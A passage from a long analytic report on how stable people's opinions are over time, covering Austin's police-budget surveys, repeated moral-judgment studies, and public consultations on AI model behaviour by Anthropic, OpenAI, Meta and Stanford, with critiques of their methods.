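The researchers also used k-means, an algorithm that groups people with similar answers, to sort respondents into three clusters. Two of the clusters wanted to cut the police budget but disagreed about taxes and fees. The third did not want the cut, and it dominated until the killing. Afterwards the three were about equally common. In 14 participatory budgeting elections on the same team's platform, the mix of clusters hardly changed while voting was open, so the shift in Austin was not an ordinary fluctuation. But Gelauff and Goel acknowledge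 that a change in who took part would produce the same pattern as people changing their minds.

Turnout could explain much of the result. At most 2,500 people had responded by 25 May, and well over 30,000 did so in the next two weeks or so. Austin has almost a million residents. If 43% of its adults already wanted to cut the police budget, that was several hundred thousand people, and 30,000 of them could have responded without anybody changing their mind.

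### Whether the shift lasted

Gelauff and Goel therefore rely on the 2021 exercise, which drew 1,525 valid responses from people whose ages, incomes and housing resembled those of the May 2020 respondents. Among those who answered the spending questions, 33% wanted a significant cut in the police budget, compared with 12% before the killing, and 28% wanted a significant increase. Gelauff and Goel conclude that the shift had persisted and that the two sides had moved further apart.

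Support for any cut rose from 43% to 93%, then fell to 45%. By the usual measure, almost none of the increase persisted (a retention share of 0.04). That figure is not much use here, because the organisers had asked different people a different question about a different budget.

The most important change is that Austin's council had reduced police funding in the meantime, so people in 2021 were judging a lower budget. A resident who was happy with the original budget would have chosen no change in May 2020 and an increase in 2021. This could explain much of the rise in support for an increase, from 22% to 41%, without anyone changing their mind. It also makes the 45% who wanted a further cut more notable. Some of those who had wanted a small cut in 2020 had now got it, so we would expect that share to fall if opinions had stayed the same.

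The new question format supports the same conclusion about cuts. In 2020 the total had to balance, and the police received about 40% of the money, so they were the obvious source of funds for anything else. In 2021 respondents rated each service on a five-point scale from a significant decrease to a significant increase, and they could give more to every service. Those who still chose a cut presumably wanted it for its own sake. But the new format undermines the comparison of 12% with 33%, because a significant cut in 2020 meant moving at least 3% of the police budget elsewhere, step by step, while in 2021 respondents only had to tick a box.

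Support for a higher property tax fell to 28%, from 50.1% across the whole 2020 exercise. Much of that 50.1% came from young renters who joined after the killing, so the 41% recorded in May 2020 is a fairer comparison, and the drop of 13 points is still large. Whatever made people more willing to pay in June 2020 had gone a year later, and it would take stronger evidence to treat the shift on policing as an exception.

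Gelauff and Goel invited people who had taken part in 2021 to complete a follow-up survey, and 204 did. Of these, 40% said they now favored a smaller police force than they had a year or two earlier, 25% said they favored a larger one, and 34% said their view had not changed. Those who wanted a larger force mostly opposed the cut, and those who wanted a smaller one mostly supported it or wanted a deeper one. This is consistent with the two sides having moved apart.

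But the people surveyed were recalling their earlier opinions, and the Finnish participants in the previous section were poor at noticing changes in their own opinions. The people surveyed had also volunteered twice, first for the exercise and then for the survey. When they ranked three sample budgets, 59% preferred the one with a significant police cut, although only 33% of respondents in the main exercise had asked for such a cut. These volunteers were probably more critical of the police than other respondents, who were also unrepresentative of the city. In the 2021 exercise, 79% of respondents were white, compared with 49% of the city's population.

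The claim that opinions changed lastingly is plausible but goes beyond the data. Some residents very likely did change their minds, in both directions. The best sign is that demand for further cuts held steady even though the baseline was lower. How many residents changed their minds is unknown, because nobody questioned the same people in both 2020 and 2021. Gelauff and Goel recommend following a panel of residents for several years.

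The city's budget decisions don't show what residents thought. After the first exercise, officials proposed cutting the police budget by 2.5%, close to the 3% cut the researchers found when they combined all the responses. The council then made a larger cut, but reversed most of it in 2021 because a new Texas law penalised cities that cut police spending.

### How much the ballot alone can change

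When a city changes its voting method between two years, some of the difference in the results comes from the method itself. Researchers can estimate how much by having the same people vote on the same projects with both methods, with no time to change their minds in between.

In *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens*, Yang, Hausladen and colleagues (2023) asked 180 students in Zurich to vote on 24 imaginary city projects in six formats, one after another. The students could earn up to 20 francs, depending on how much funding their choices won. In one format they picked five projects, and in another they picked five and ranked them. Only 41% chose the same five both times, and 23% changed at least two. At most, about five in six choices stayed the same between these two formats, even within one sitting.

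That is far more agreement than chance would produce, since two random lists of five would usually share only one project. But some of the Zurich students may have made slips, and others were probably torn between their fifth and sixth choices. So if a city's voters replaced one choice in six from one year to the next, their priorities need not have changed.

The group's results varied much less across formats than its members' votes did. Five of the six formats spread support across the projects in nearly the same way. When the projects with the most votes won, switching format changed the decision on an average of 1.7 of the 24 projects. The sixth format let people select as many projects as they liked. They chose more than ten on average, which narrowed the gap in support between strong and weak projects.

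Real voters also expressed recognisably the same preferences when they voted in two formats. Gelauff and Goel (2024), in *Rank, Pack, or Approve*, studied elections in which people filled in an official ballot and then, if willing, a second one in another format. In most elections, the typical voter's second ballot overlapped with their first at least as much as any other voter's second ballot did.

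Voters nevertheless tended to choose more expensive projects when the ballot limited the number of projects than when their choices had to fit the budget. In 17 elections where voters used both ballots, the projects they chose without the budget limit were significantly more expensive in 14 and significantly cheaper in two. The average price of a chosen project was higher by about 4% of the whole budget, or $40,000 for a budget of $1 million.

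Austin made a similar change in 2021, when it stopped requiring respondents to balance the budget. That alone may explain some of the increase in support for police funding, because people no longer had to take the money from another service. But the form had not changed when support for cuts jumped in June 2020, so that jump came from some mixture of new opinions and new participants.

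## Asking people the same moral question again

In nearly every follow-up so far, something happened between the two surveys that could have changed the answers, such as a weekend of debate about taxes, an election or a change in who took part. Some people would have changed their answers anyway. Researchers have estimated how many by asking people the same moral questions several times within days or weeks, without supplying arguments, news or discussion in between.

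### Ten sessions of kidney choices

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people online which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session had 60 choices, and participants could complete up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their details reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise. The researchers ran the study twice and analysed the answers of 19 people the first time and 52 the second.

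In the six cases designed to be easy, people made their usual choice at least 99% of the time. They were less consistent in the hard cases. In one, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, supported an elderly relative and had waited longer, while the second would gain 20 years and could work twice as many hours, but was obese. Participants chose the first patient 53% of the time, and on average they departed from their own usual choice about 14% of the time. Across the four cases that divided people most, this average ranged from 10 to 14%, a little below the 10 to 18% given in the paper's abstract. Only five of the 52 people in the second study made the same choice every time a case was repeated.

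Carelessness explains little of this. In the second study participants had to confirm each choice, and they changed it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over the answers that broke with their usual choice (an average of 13.7 seconds against 9.1 in the case just described). The closeness of the decision mattered most. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each detail and used the weights to score the two patients. The closer the scores, the more often the person's choice varied. The number of details that differed mattered much less. People almost never wavered over one case in which all five details differed but most of them favoured the same patient.

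Some of this variation may occur without any change of view. A person who thinks two patients have equal claims can pick one on Monday and the other on Thursday.

### Measuring the stability of answers and of rules

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with many more people. Of the 1,410 who took part, only 132 completed all five sessions, and the analysis covered the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three. The sessions were about 45 hours apart, and a full set took a little over eight days. Each session contained 60 comparisons between patients described by eight features, such as child dependants, past violent crimes and the chance that the body would reject the organ. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session.

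The first of their two main measures concerns the repeated cases:

response stability = times the person made their usual choice ÷ times they saw the case

Someone who saw a case six times and chose the same patient five times has a response stability of 83%. On average, participants departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features were evenly divided.

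This measure overstates stability because it defines a person's usual choice as whichever one they made more often. Someone who tossed a coin every time would still appear about 66% stable over six showings. The 404 participants had also kept doing a repetitive task for at least three sessions, so they were probably more conscientious than the people who dropped out.

The second measure, model stability, uses all 60 choices in a session. The researchers fitted a statistical rule to each person's choices in each session, estimating how much every feature counted. They then applied the rules from two sessions to 10,000 random pairs of patients and checked how often both rules picked the same one. Since two unrelated rules would sometimes agree by luck, they corrected for chance:

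model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two rules agree on 80% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.3 divided by 0.5, or 0.6.

A low score may reflect estimation error rather than a change in a person's principles, because each rule is estimated from only 60 choices. Boerstler and colleagues tested this with simulated participants who followed one fixed rule without error. Rules fitted to different sessions of the same simulated participant agreed on about 88% of cases, compared with about 80% for real people, before any correction for chance. More than half of the apparent disagreement would therefore have arisen even if people had been perfectly consistent.

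Boerstler and colleagues were surprised that rules fitted to two different people agreed almost as often, in about 74% of cases. But they fitted those rules to all of each person's sessions, which makes them more accurate than rules fitted to a single session. A fair comparison would probably show that people agree with themselves considerably more than with others.

In the larger study, agreement between a person's rules fell as the time between sessions grew. Such a decline suggests, by the test Converse applied to his survey data, that some people's rules were changing and not just varying at random. The decline was slight, with a correlation of −0.12, and that figure combines people who kept to the schedule with people who took longer and may have been less careful.

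### Simpler rules and random variation

To find out why people varied, Keswani and colleagues divided participants at the median on each measure. Of these, 147 were in the steadier half on both measures, 153 were in the less steady half on both, and 104 were in the steadier half on only one. A median split puts about half of the participants on each side however steady they are, so the group sizes don't show how common instability is.

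Over the sessions, people with steady answers tended to base their choices more and more on the feature that mattered most to them. They may have been working out what they cared about, or they may have been getting tired of reading eight facts about each patient. Keswani and colleagues consider both explanations and can't choose between them. A steady answer isn't necessarily a considered one, because someone who looks only at each patient's criminal record will rarely contradict themselves.

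For the others, random variation seems to have mattered more. In one group of 55, answers to the repeated cases varied but the fitted rules stayed much the same, as one would expect of people who consider many factors and often find the decision close. Among the 153 who were less steady on both measures, the estimated weights changed from session to session. Keswani and colleagues report that these changes grew strongly over time, but their measure adds each session's change to the previous total, so it can only go up. Weights estimated from erratic answers will also change, even if the person's priorities don't.

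These explanations bear on which of two conflicting answers an AI should follow, but a record of choices doesn't contain people's reasons.

Keswani and colleagues also trained AI models to predict each participant's choices. When a model was trained on one person's answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least steady group than for the steadiest. The gap was 5 points for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, trained on everyone's answers together. The paper gives these differences as 5 to 16%, which could be mistaken for a small relative increase. With training on the first session only, for example, the error rate on later choices started at about 14% for the steadiest group and 24% for the least steady. Errors also increased with time since training, most clearly for the least steady group.

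Better models could remove only some of these errors. If someone makes their usual choice 85% of the time, a model that always predicts that choice will be wrong 15% of the time. A model can do better only if it can also predict when the person will choose differently.

### What random answers do to a group's result

Suppose a woman gives her usual answer to a question 90% of the time. If she is asked twice, the probability that she gives her usual answer once and the other answer once is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. A researcher who saw only those two conflicting answers could not tell which was her usual one.

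Now suppose that 55% of a large population really favour a proposal and that everyone, on both sides, errs in this way. The survey will record 90% of the supporters and 10% of the opponents as being in favour:

0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.54

The majority shrinks by one percentage point. Random variation moves the result towards 50%, but not past it, as long as people give their usual answer more than half the time and are equally likely to err in either direction.

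In a small group, the errors may not cancel out. If 14 of 25 jurors really support a recommendation and each juror has a 10% chance of voting against their own view, a majority will vote against it about one time in five. With 55 supporters in a panel of 100, this will happen about one time in 15, and with 550 in a survey of 1,000, practically never.

Errors in people's answers change rankings more easily than majorities. If 76% of 1,000 people really regard one principle as essential and 75% regard another that way, a survey with the same error rate will put the two in the wrong order more than a quarter of the time, assuming that errors on the two questions are unrelated. A developer who follows the exact order of closely ranked principles may be following noise, even with a large sample.

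Errors that are more common on one side are more dangerous. If 20% of supporters but only 5% of opponents answer contrary to their own view, perhaps because the wording makes one side sound harsh, true support of 55% will appear as 46%. Adding participants wouldn't correct this, and the same misleading result could recur every year, making it seem reliable.

Boerstler and colleagues warn that instability makes it hard to be certain of the 53% majority in the kidney case described above. But each person judged the case up to 20 times, so most of their random errors would have averaged out. The small sample, 52 people, is a greater source of uncertainty.

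In the deliberative polls, ordinary response instability on this scale could account for all the changes of side on the euro in the months after the Danish event. It can't easily explain why support in Kaposvár for a government duty to provide jobs fell so steeply and then recovered, since random errors in opposite directions largely cancel out.

Random errors don't bias the retention share much either, provided that people are equally erratic at every survey. With a 10% error rate, all differences between surveys shrink by a fifth, which leaves their ratio unchanged. But deliberation may itself make people less erratic, as Zaller and Feldman's theory suggests. Suppose 80% of participants favour a proposal throughout, and that they err 20% of the time before the event, 5% at the end and 20% again six months later. Recorded support will go from 68% to 77% and back to 68%. The retention share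 will be zero, although nobody ever changed their mind. Researchers could check for this by asking the same questions twice before the event and twice after it, a week apart each time.

### Moral dilemmas and general principles

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked people about six dilemmas in which someone could save several lives by causing one death, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway railway car. Participants answered on a seven-point scale three times, six to eight days apart. On average, 14% moved from one side of the midpoint to the other between the first two rounds, and 12% between the second and third. Over the first week, 54% of people reversed at least one judgment, but only about 5% reversed three or more.

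In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) compared the dilemmas with general statements from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, such as the claim that it is wrong for rich children to inherit a lot of money while poor children inherit nothing. The data on the statements came from a panel study by Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith. The ranges in the table cover five moral themes, including harm, fairness and loyalty.

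| Judgments | People | Time between surveys | Reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, first to second survey | 241 | 6–8 days | 14 |
| Dilemmas, second to third survey | 241 | 6–8 days | 12 |
| General statements, first to second survey | 127 | About 2.5 years | 13–20 |
| General statements, second to third survey | 127 | About 1 year | 10–15 |

People reversed their views on general statements about as often after years as they did on dilemmas after a week. This may mean that general principles are steadier, since people had far longer to change their minds about them. But if most reversals are random, they will appear the first time a question is repeated and hardly increase after that, so a week and a year will give similar figures for any kind of question. Rehren notes that the Hatemi team might have found fewer reversals over a shorter interval. Nobody had asked the same people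 both kinds of question at the same intervals, so the comparison can't show whether general principles are steadier.

Rehren's analysis of three successive answers roughly indicates how much of the change was random. If a person's answers scatter around a fixed view, a jump in one direction tends to be followed by a move back. With equal scatter each time, every point of change in one interval should go with half a point of change the other way in the next. If all the changes lasted, there would be no such link. The observed reversal was 0.39 points for the dilemmas and 0.32 for the general statements. On this simple model, scatter accounts for nearly four fifths of the variation in people's changes on the dilemmas and about two thirds on the general statements. The rest would be lasting change, with more of it over the longer intervals, as expected. This is only a rough estimate, because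 people may have become less erratic with practice.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found little sign that people had changed their answers for good reasons. Those who changed in the first week were more likely to change again in the second. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking changed no more than others. About 16% said they had changed their mind about a dilemma after thinking or talking about it, but they accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. None of this rules out reasoned change, since someone can reconsider twice, and people's reports about their own changes of mind are unreliable.

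### Letting people reconsider

People correct some of their inconsistencies when they get the chance. In the largest of three studies described in *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 people judged five pairs of cases that the researchers regarded as morally equivalent, then judged them again in the same short session. At first they gave different answers to the two cases in 62% of the pairs. The researchers added up the sizes of these differences for each person and calculated how much the total fell in the second round.

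Inconsistency fell by 23% on average among people who saw the cases one at a time again, and by 38% among those who saw each pair side by side. A third group also saw their earlier answers and had to say whether these were consistent. Their inconsistency fell by 48%, but the difference between the second and third groups could be due to chance. Many inconsistencies remained, including some that people had acknowledged. Across the three groups, people fully resolved 46% of the inconsistent pairs and left 30% unchanged.

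The experiment concerns consistency between similar cases, not stability over time. Someone could make two answers consistent one day and reverse both a few days later. Still, noticing that two cases are alike gives a person a reason to treat them alike next time, so reconsideration might make answers more stable. To find out, the researchers would have to question the same people again after a few weeks.

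Showing cases side by side may also change which answer people settle on. In six studies with 719 participants, *Moral Preference Reversals* reports that people who judged two acts separately thought it worse to kill one person directly to save many than to kill one person indirectly to save a few. When people saw both acts together, the order reversed. So when organisers use side-by-side comparison to make answers more consistent, the method can also favour one answer over another.

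### Why two weeks are not enough

Repeating a survey within days measures how erratic people's answers are when little has happened to them. Over several years they may lose a job, have children or spend hundreds of hours talking to AI models, and any of these could change what they want from those models. Keswani and colleagues expect larger changes over longer periods. Extending their trend from eight days to two years would be a mistake, because the small decline they observed may reflect simplification or fatigue during a repetitive task. A population could also answer consistently this month and hold a different view after a scandal next year.

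The surveys are also a poor substitute for group deliberation. In the kidney studies, people usually decided within seconds, without hearing from a transplant surgeon or a patient, and never had to defend a choice to someone who disagreed. Some may have been deciding for the first time what they thought about drinkers or people with criminal records. A citizens' panel can spend hours on one such question, which might make its members' answers either more stable or less stable.

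In *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?*, Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (2025) report two experiments with samples representative of the British population (814 and 1,623 people). Participants were more likely to recognise inconsistency in someone else's judgments than in their own. If a panel member wants a model to be honest in one case but to tell a white lie in a very similar one, another member may notice the inconsistency and point it out. Neither the kidney surveys nor the reconsideration experiments can show whether the first member would then give the same answer six months later.

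## Public input on AI models and whether it has been repeated

Since 2023, AI developers have asked the public how models should behave, but none appears to have asked the same people the same questions again months later. Anthropic and OpenAI each consulted about a thousand people. Meta has held several consultations, with new people and new questions each time. Pollsters and academics repeat their questions, but they mostly ask how people feel about AI and how often they use it, so developers learn little from the answers about what people want a model to do.

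### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that develops ways for the public to influence AI, asked about 1,000 American adults to help pick rules for a chatbot (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). The sample was roughly representative by age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an open-source platform, to vote on existing rules or add their own.

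In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) turned the results into a constitution, trained models and evaluated them, including for political ideology. Anthropic (2023) argued in a policy brief that bringing public input directly into a model this way increases representation and accountability.

The public constitution had only a small effect on the models Anthropic released. For its Claude 3 models in 2024, the company added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to its own constitution. In January 2026 it replaced that constitution. Fortune (2026) describes the old one as a list of principles from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the new one as a detailed document explaining what Claude is, how it should behave and what values it should have. Anthropic now wanted its models to apply broad principles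 with judgement instead of following specific rules mechanically.

The participants may have held the same views throughout these years. Their influence depended much more on which of their rules the company chose to use and what kind of document it wanted than on whether their views changed.

Polis records votes on short, fixed statements, which would make it easier to ask participants again. But participants could add rules to the list, so it changed during the exercise. A fair repeat would give everyone the final list, preferably twice in the first week or two, to measure how often people contradict themselves.

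### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

In August 2025 OpenAI published *Collective alignment*, which compares the company's Model Spec with the views of just over 1,000 people. The participants lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States, and all could read English. They did not read the Spec. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained the ranking. Three of the responses represented different opinions about the best answer, and the fourth came from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

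OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement with the Spec is hard to interpret without knowing how often participants would make the same choice again. In the larger kidney study, people departed from their own usual choice 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the case. If OpenAI's participants did so 10% of the time, and the 80% counts choices between two responses, the Spec would match about 88% of their usual choices. At 20%, it would match all of them. OpenAI's account does not mention any repeated prompts, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 20% is disagreement with the Spec and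 how much is participants answering inconsistently.

To find possible changes to the Spec, OpenAI had a researcher read the participants' answers and draft proposals. A reasoning model separately drafted its own and tested whether they brought the Spec's rankings closer to the participants'. Some proposals clarified wording that left room for doubt, where the Spec already intended what participants wanted. Others would have changed a principle. Staff adopted some proposals, deferred others to later work and declined the rest, either on principle or because they were impractical. They were less willing to change the rules with the highest authority in the Spec. They also weighed risks that participants had not been asked to consider, such as the risk that a permissive rule could allow mass manipulation.

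Participants never gave their opinion of the final proposals. OpenAI acknowledges that establishing what people wanted "would require going back to ask humans directly about the proposed change". It also lists as a limitation that the survey's methods do not yet capture how principles shift over time. It calls the work a first iteration and hopes to include more people, but does not mention returning to the same participants.

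A repeat would need to hold the Spec and the ranking model constant as well as the participants, because agreement depends on all three. OpenAI was about to revise the Spec, and different models interpret the same text differently. If agreement fell from 80% to 70% with a new Spec and a new ranking model, public opinion might not have changed. OpenAI has published its data, so researchers could give people the original prompts again and compare the two sets of human rankings directly.

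### Meta's forums and the forum on AI agents

Meta consults the public through "community forums", online deliberative polls that it runs with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. It began in 2022 with a 257-person pilot on climate misinformation and a much larger forum on bullying in the metaverse, its name for shared virtual worlds. Meta lists three later forums on AI.

| Date | Countries | Participants | Main question |
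|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 | Which principles should guide how generative AI deals with users? |
| October 2024 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 | How should AI agents personalise what they do and interact with users? |
| November 2025 | India, United States | 503 | How should people use AI agents, and where are they most valuable? |

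Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) released the results of the company's first community forum on AI and promised a similar forum on governing principles in several more countries. The second forum was held in five new countries, but with different questions. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* describes a move from basic principles to particular trade-offs, such as those involved in human-like AI. The technology had also changed. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) notes that since the previous forum people had begun trying AI agents, which are systems that carry out actions for a user. A developer has good reason to ask about its latest products, but if it replaces all its questions,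 it can't tell whether opinion has changed.

Participants in 2024 supported agents that remember earlier conversations, especially if users could see and control this. They preferred agents adapted to their culture or region over standardised ones. According to Stanford's account, they also favoured human-like agents that respond to emotional cues. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* leaves this finding out of its summary.

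Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta for the November 2025 forum on agents. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants accepted agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for complex medical or financial ones, though less so if the user had to give final approval. Participants wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. They also favoured culturally adapted agents, provided the agent asked users about their preferences rather than guessing from their location or language.

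These two forums are the closest any developer has come to repeating a public input exercise. They were held a year apart with different participants, and India was the only country in both. Both groups favoured cultural adaptation, transparency and user control. This is some evidence that the preferences are widespread, but the wording and the products discussed had changed. Also, few people are likely to refuse more control unless they are told what they would give up for it.

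In the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, the organisers say they want informed opinion that can provide "durable steers" while the technology changes rapidly. Yet participants answer surveys only before and after each forum, so the surveys can't show whether their opinions last. The Lab planned another forum for 2026, with more companies and a wider range of subjects.

Meta names one product change that came out of its forums, a tool called mute assist that automatically detects speech in public virtual worlds. It offered the tool to creators after the metaverse forum. Its pages on the 2024 and 2025 AI forums describe what participants wanted but no resulting change to a model or product. Meta's *Governance Innovation* also describes a pilot programme, Community Alignment, that uses the preferences of a diverse range of users in developing models.

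The Lab announced follow-up calls with participants from every forum since 2022 to tell them what the organisers had learned and what Meta was doing about it. The announcement includes no plan to ask whether they still held the same views. Repeating a few of the original questions on those calls would have been an easy way to find out.

### How much the forums rearranged opinion

The surveys from before and after the forums do show how far participants' views moved relative to one another. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the answers of 6,342 participants in the 2022 metaverse forum and 1,529 in the 2023 forum on generative AI. They compared both sets of answers with those of control groups that took the same surveys without reading the briefing or discussing anything.

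They used Kendall's rank correlation, written τ (tau). To calculate it, take every possible pair of participants and check whether the one who rated a proposal higher before the forum still rated it higher afterwards:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Suppose three people rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8. If each rating rises by one point, the average rises but the order stays the same, so τ is 1. If the ratings instead become 6, 5 and 8, the first two people swap places. Two of the three pairs are still in the same order and one is reversed, so τ is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or 0.33. Random answers would give a τ of about 0.

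The table gives the median τ across all the opinion questions, and the share of pairs in the opposite order that this implies.

| Forum | τ, participants | τ, controls | Pairs in opposite order, participants (%) | Pairs in opposite order, controls (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaverse, 2022 | 0.248 | 0.296 | 38 | 35 |
| Generative AI, 2023 | 0.327 | 0.385 | 34 | 31 |

Deliberation changed people's positions relative to one another more than surveys alone did on 97% of the questions in 2022 and 93% in 2023. These percentages measure only how consistent the difference was. In the AI forum, its size was about 3 pairs in every 100. The same people answered all 44 questions, so the results on different questions are not independent.

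In 2023, nearly a third of pairs changed order among people in the control group, who had only filled in a survey twice. Some of these swaps are trivial, because two people who gave the same rating in one survey and neighbouring ratings in the other count as having swapped about half the time. Even so, a developer who looked only at participants would credit deliberation with much movement that would have happened without it.

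Goyal and colleagues suggest that the additional reordering reflects people reconsidering their views rather than all drifting in the same direction. Hearing both sides may also have left people ambivalent and made their answers more erratic, which would lower τ too.

A follow-up survey could distinguish between these explanations. If participants had settled views by the end of the forum, their order then should match their order six months later more closely than the control group's second set of answers matches its third. If the discussion had unsettled them, the match should be looser than the control group's. Goyal and colleagues ran surveys only before and after the forum, so we can't tell from a low τ in their data whether the new opinions lasted.

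The forums also led some people to form an opinion for the first time. Among participants in the 2023 forum, the share of "no opinion" answers fell from 9.2% to 5.9%, while in the control group it stayed at just over 8%. The rank correlation leaves out anyone who had no opinion in one or both surveys. The people who formed new opinions would be worth following up, because in Kaposvár most of the changes on the unfamiliar subject of European integration had disappeared a year later.

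A third event, where 617 students from 38 American colleges discussed political and economic reforms, offers some evidence about why opinions move. Goyal and colleagues used AI models to rate 6,232 statements from the discussions. When a group's statements were one point more supportive of a proposal (on a scale from 0 to 2), the group's average opinion moved 1.6 points further in its favour (on a scale from 0 to 10). Participants who had said nothing about the proposal moved too. The link was stronger in groups that backed up their views with examples, which suggests that people were responding to reasons and not just joining the majority. But the event had no control group, and some people may have spoken in favour because the briefing had already persuaded them. Nobody checked whether opinions moved back after people left their groups.

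### Repeated surveys of beliefs and use

The Collective Intelligence Project gathers public input more regularly than any developer. In its Global Dialogues, it questions people around the world roughly every two months through an interface that uses AI to draw out their reasons. *How the World Lives with AI*, its report for 2025, covers seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. It presents most findings as single figures for the year rather than as trends from round to round.

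The exception is a question about whether AI could make better decisions for people than their elected representatives. In the sixth round 38% agreed, and the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* notes that the result had held steady in every round. The report for the year gives 37%. But the organisation's *Democracy and AI*, a review of the same year, says that 58% agreed with nearly the same statement. That is also the share who trust chatbots more than elected representatives, so the review may have attached the number to the wrong question. Comparing the 38% with the 58% would suggest a 20-point swing in public opinion that probably did not occur. The organisation publishes its data, so researchers can check the results of each round.

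Stable totals across rounds are evidence only that views are stable in aggregate. The Project planned to add longitudinal panels in 2026, which would follow the same people over time.

Several polling series cover longer periods. Pew Research Center (2026) and Gallup (2026) track general attitudes to AI in the United States. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a monitor led by the university that also records AI use. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) summarises an annual international survey that the polling firm Ipsos has run since 2022.

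| Belief or behaviour | Results | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (US) | 50% in June 2025, 52% in June 2026 | Pew Research Center |
| AI does more harm than good (US) | 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025, 39% in 2026 | Gallup |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks (about 30 countries) | 55% in 2024, 59% in 2025 | Stanford HAI |
| Have used at least one major AI tool (US) | 50% in November 2024, 72% in the latest survey | Rutgers |

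Gallup's figures show how much the timing of a repeat can matter. Attitudes to AI improved greatly between 2023 and 2025, but by 2026 they had returned almost exactly to their 2023 level. A researcher who compared only 2023 and 2026 would have found stability and missed the change in between. Answers to Pew's question barely changed between 2025 and 2026, when Gallup found an eight-point rise. The two questions measure different attitudes, since someone can be concerned about AI without believing that it does more harm than good.

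International averages can hide changes within countries. In the Ipsos survey, the share of people who said AI products make them nervous rose by two or three percentage points worldwide between 2024 and 2025, but by 14 points in India. Meta and Stanford consulted Indians about AI agents in October 2024 and again in November 2025, but Ipsos finished its 2025 survey in early April, so its figures can't show how much public feeling changed between the two forums. The Ipsos averages also depend slightly on which countries take part, and that list has changed over the years.

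### The same Americans, four months apart

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more useful for judging whether individuals' views are stable, because it covers two surveys of mostly the same people. The Center interviewed 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July, and 1,241 people took part both times.

Overall results on two of the main questions hardly changed. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country over ten years went from 42% to 39%, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%. Neither change was statistically significant. But opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, with increases of 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. Among people interviewed both times, opposition rose 12.5 points, with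 a margin of error of about 3.5, so a change in who answered can't explain the increase.

The researchers also calculated how well each person's first answer predicted their second. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.55 for data centres, where 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 none. So although the overall result on AI's effect was steady, many individual answers must have changed in directions that cancelled out.

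Much of this was probably noise. The Center also asked how much people had heard, read or seen about AI, which can hardly go down in four months. Yet the correlation between the earlier and later answers was only 0.56, and the share answering "a great deal" fell from 27% to 23%. If people are this inconsistent about their own exposure to a subject, a correlation of 0.64 on its likely effects does not show that many of them changed their minds.

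These results are similar to those from Meta's control group. If answers followed a bell curve, a τ of 0.385 would correspond to an ordinary correlation of about 0.57. The match is rough because the questions, countries and intervals differ, but it suggests that a developer should expect individual answers to change this much even when it has done nothing to influence them.

AI use is hard to track because surveys measure it differently. The share of Annenberg's respondents who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%, and the share who used it daily or almost daily fell from 22% to 16%. Rutgers found a large increase, but it asked whether people had ever used one of the major tools, so its figure includes people who tried ChatGPT once and stopped.

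Pew finished its survey on 28 June 2026 and Annenberg on 19 July, so neither can show whether the surge of public attention to AI risk that September changed people's answers. Annenberg's panel would be well suited to finding out because it already has two sets of answers from more than 1,200 people, whereas in Austin nobody had a record of the same residents' opinions from before the protests. A third survey of the same people would show whether any change after September was larger than the usual change between surveys.

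### Principles for how AI should behave

Hardly any of these repeated questions are about what a model should do. People should revise their predictions about whether AI will harm the country as evidence comes in. But someone who changes their mind about AI's effects could hold just as firmly to the principle that a model should tell people they are talking to a machine. A fall in optimism about AI is therefore not evidence that a public constitution is out of date.

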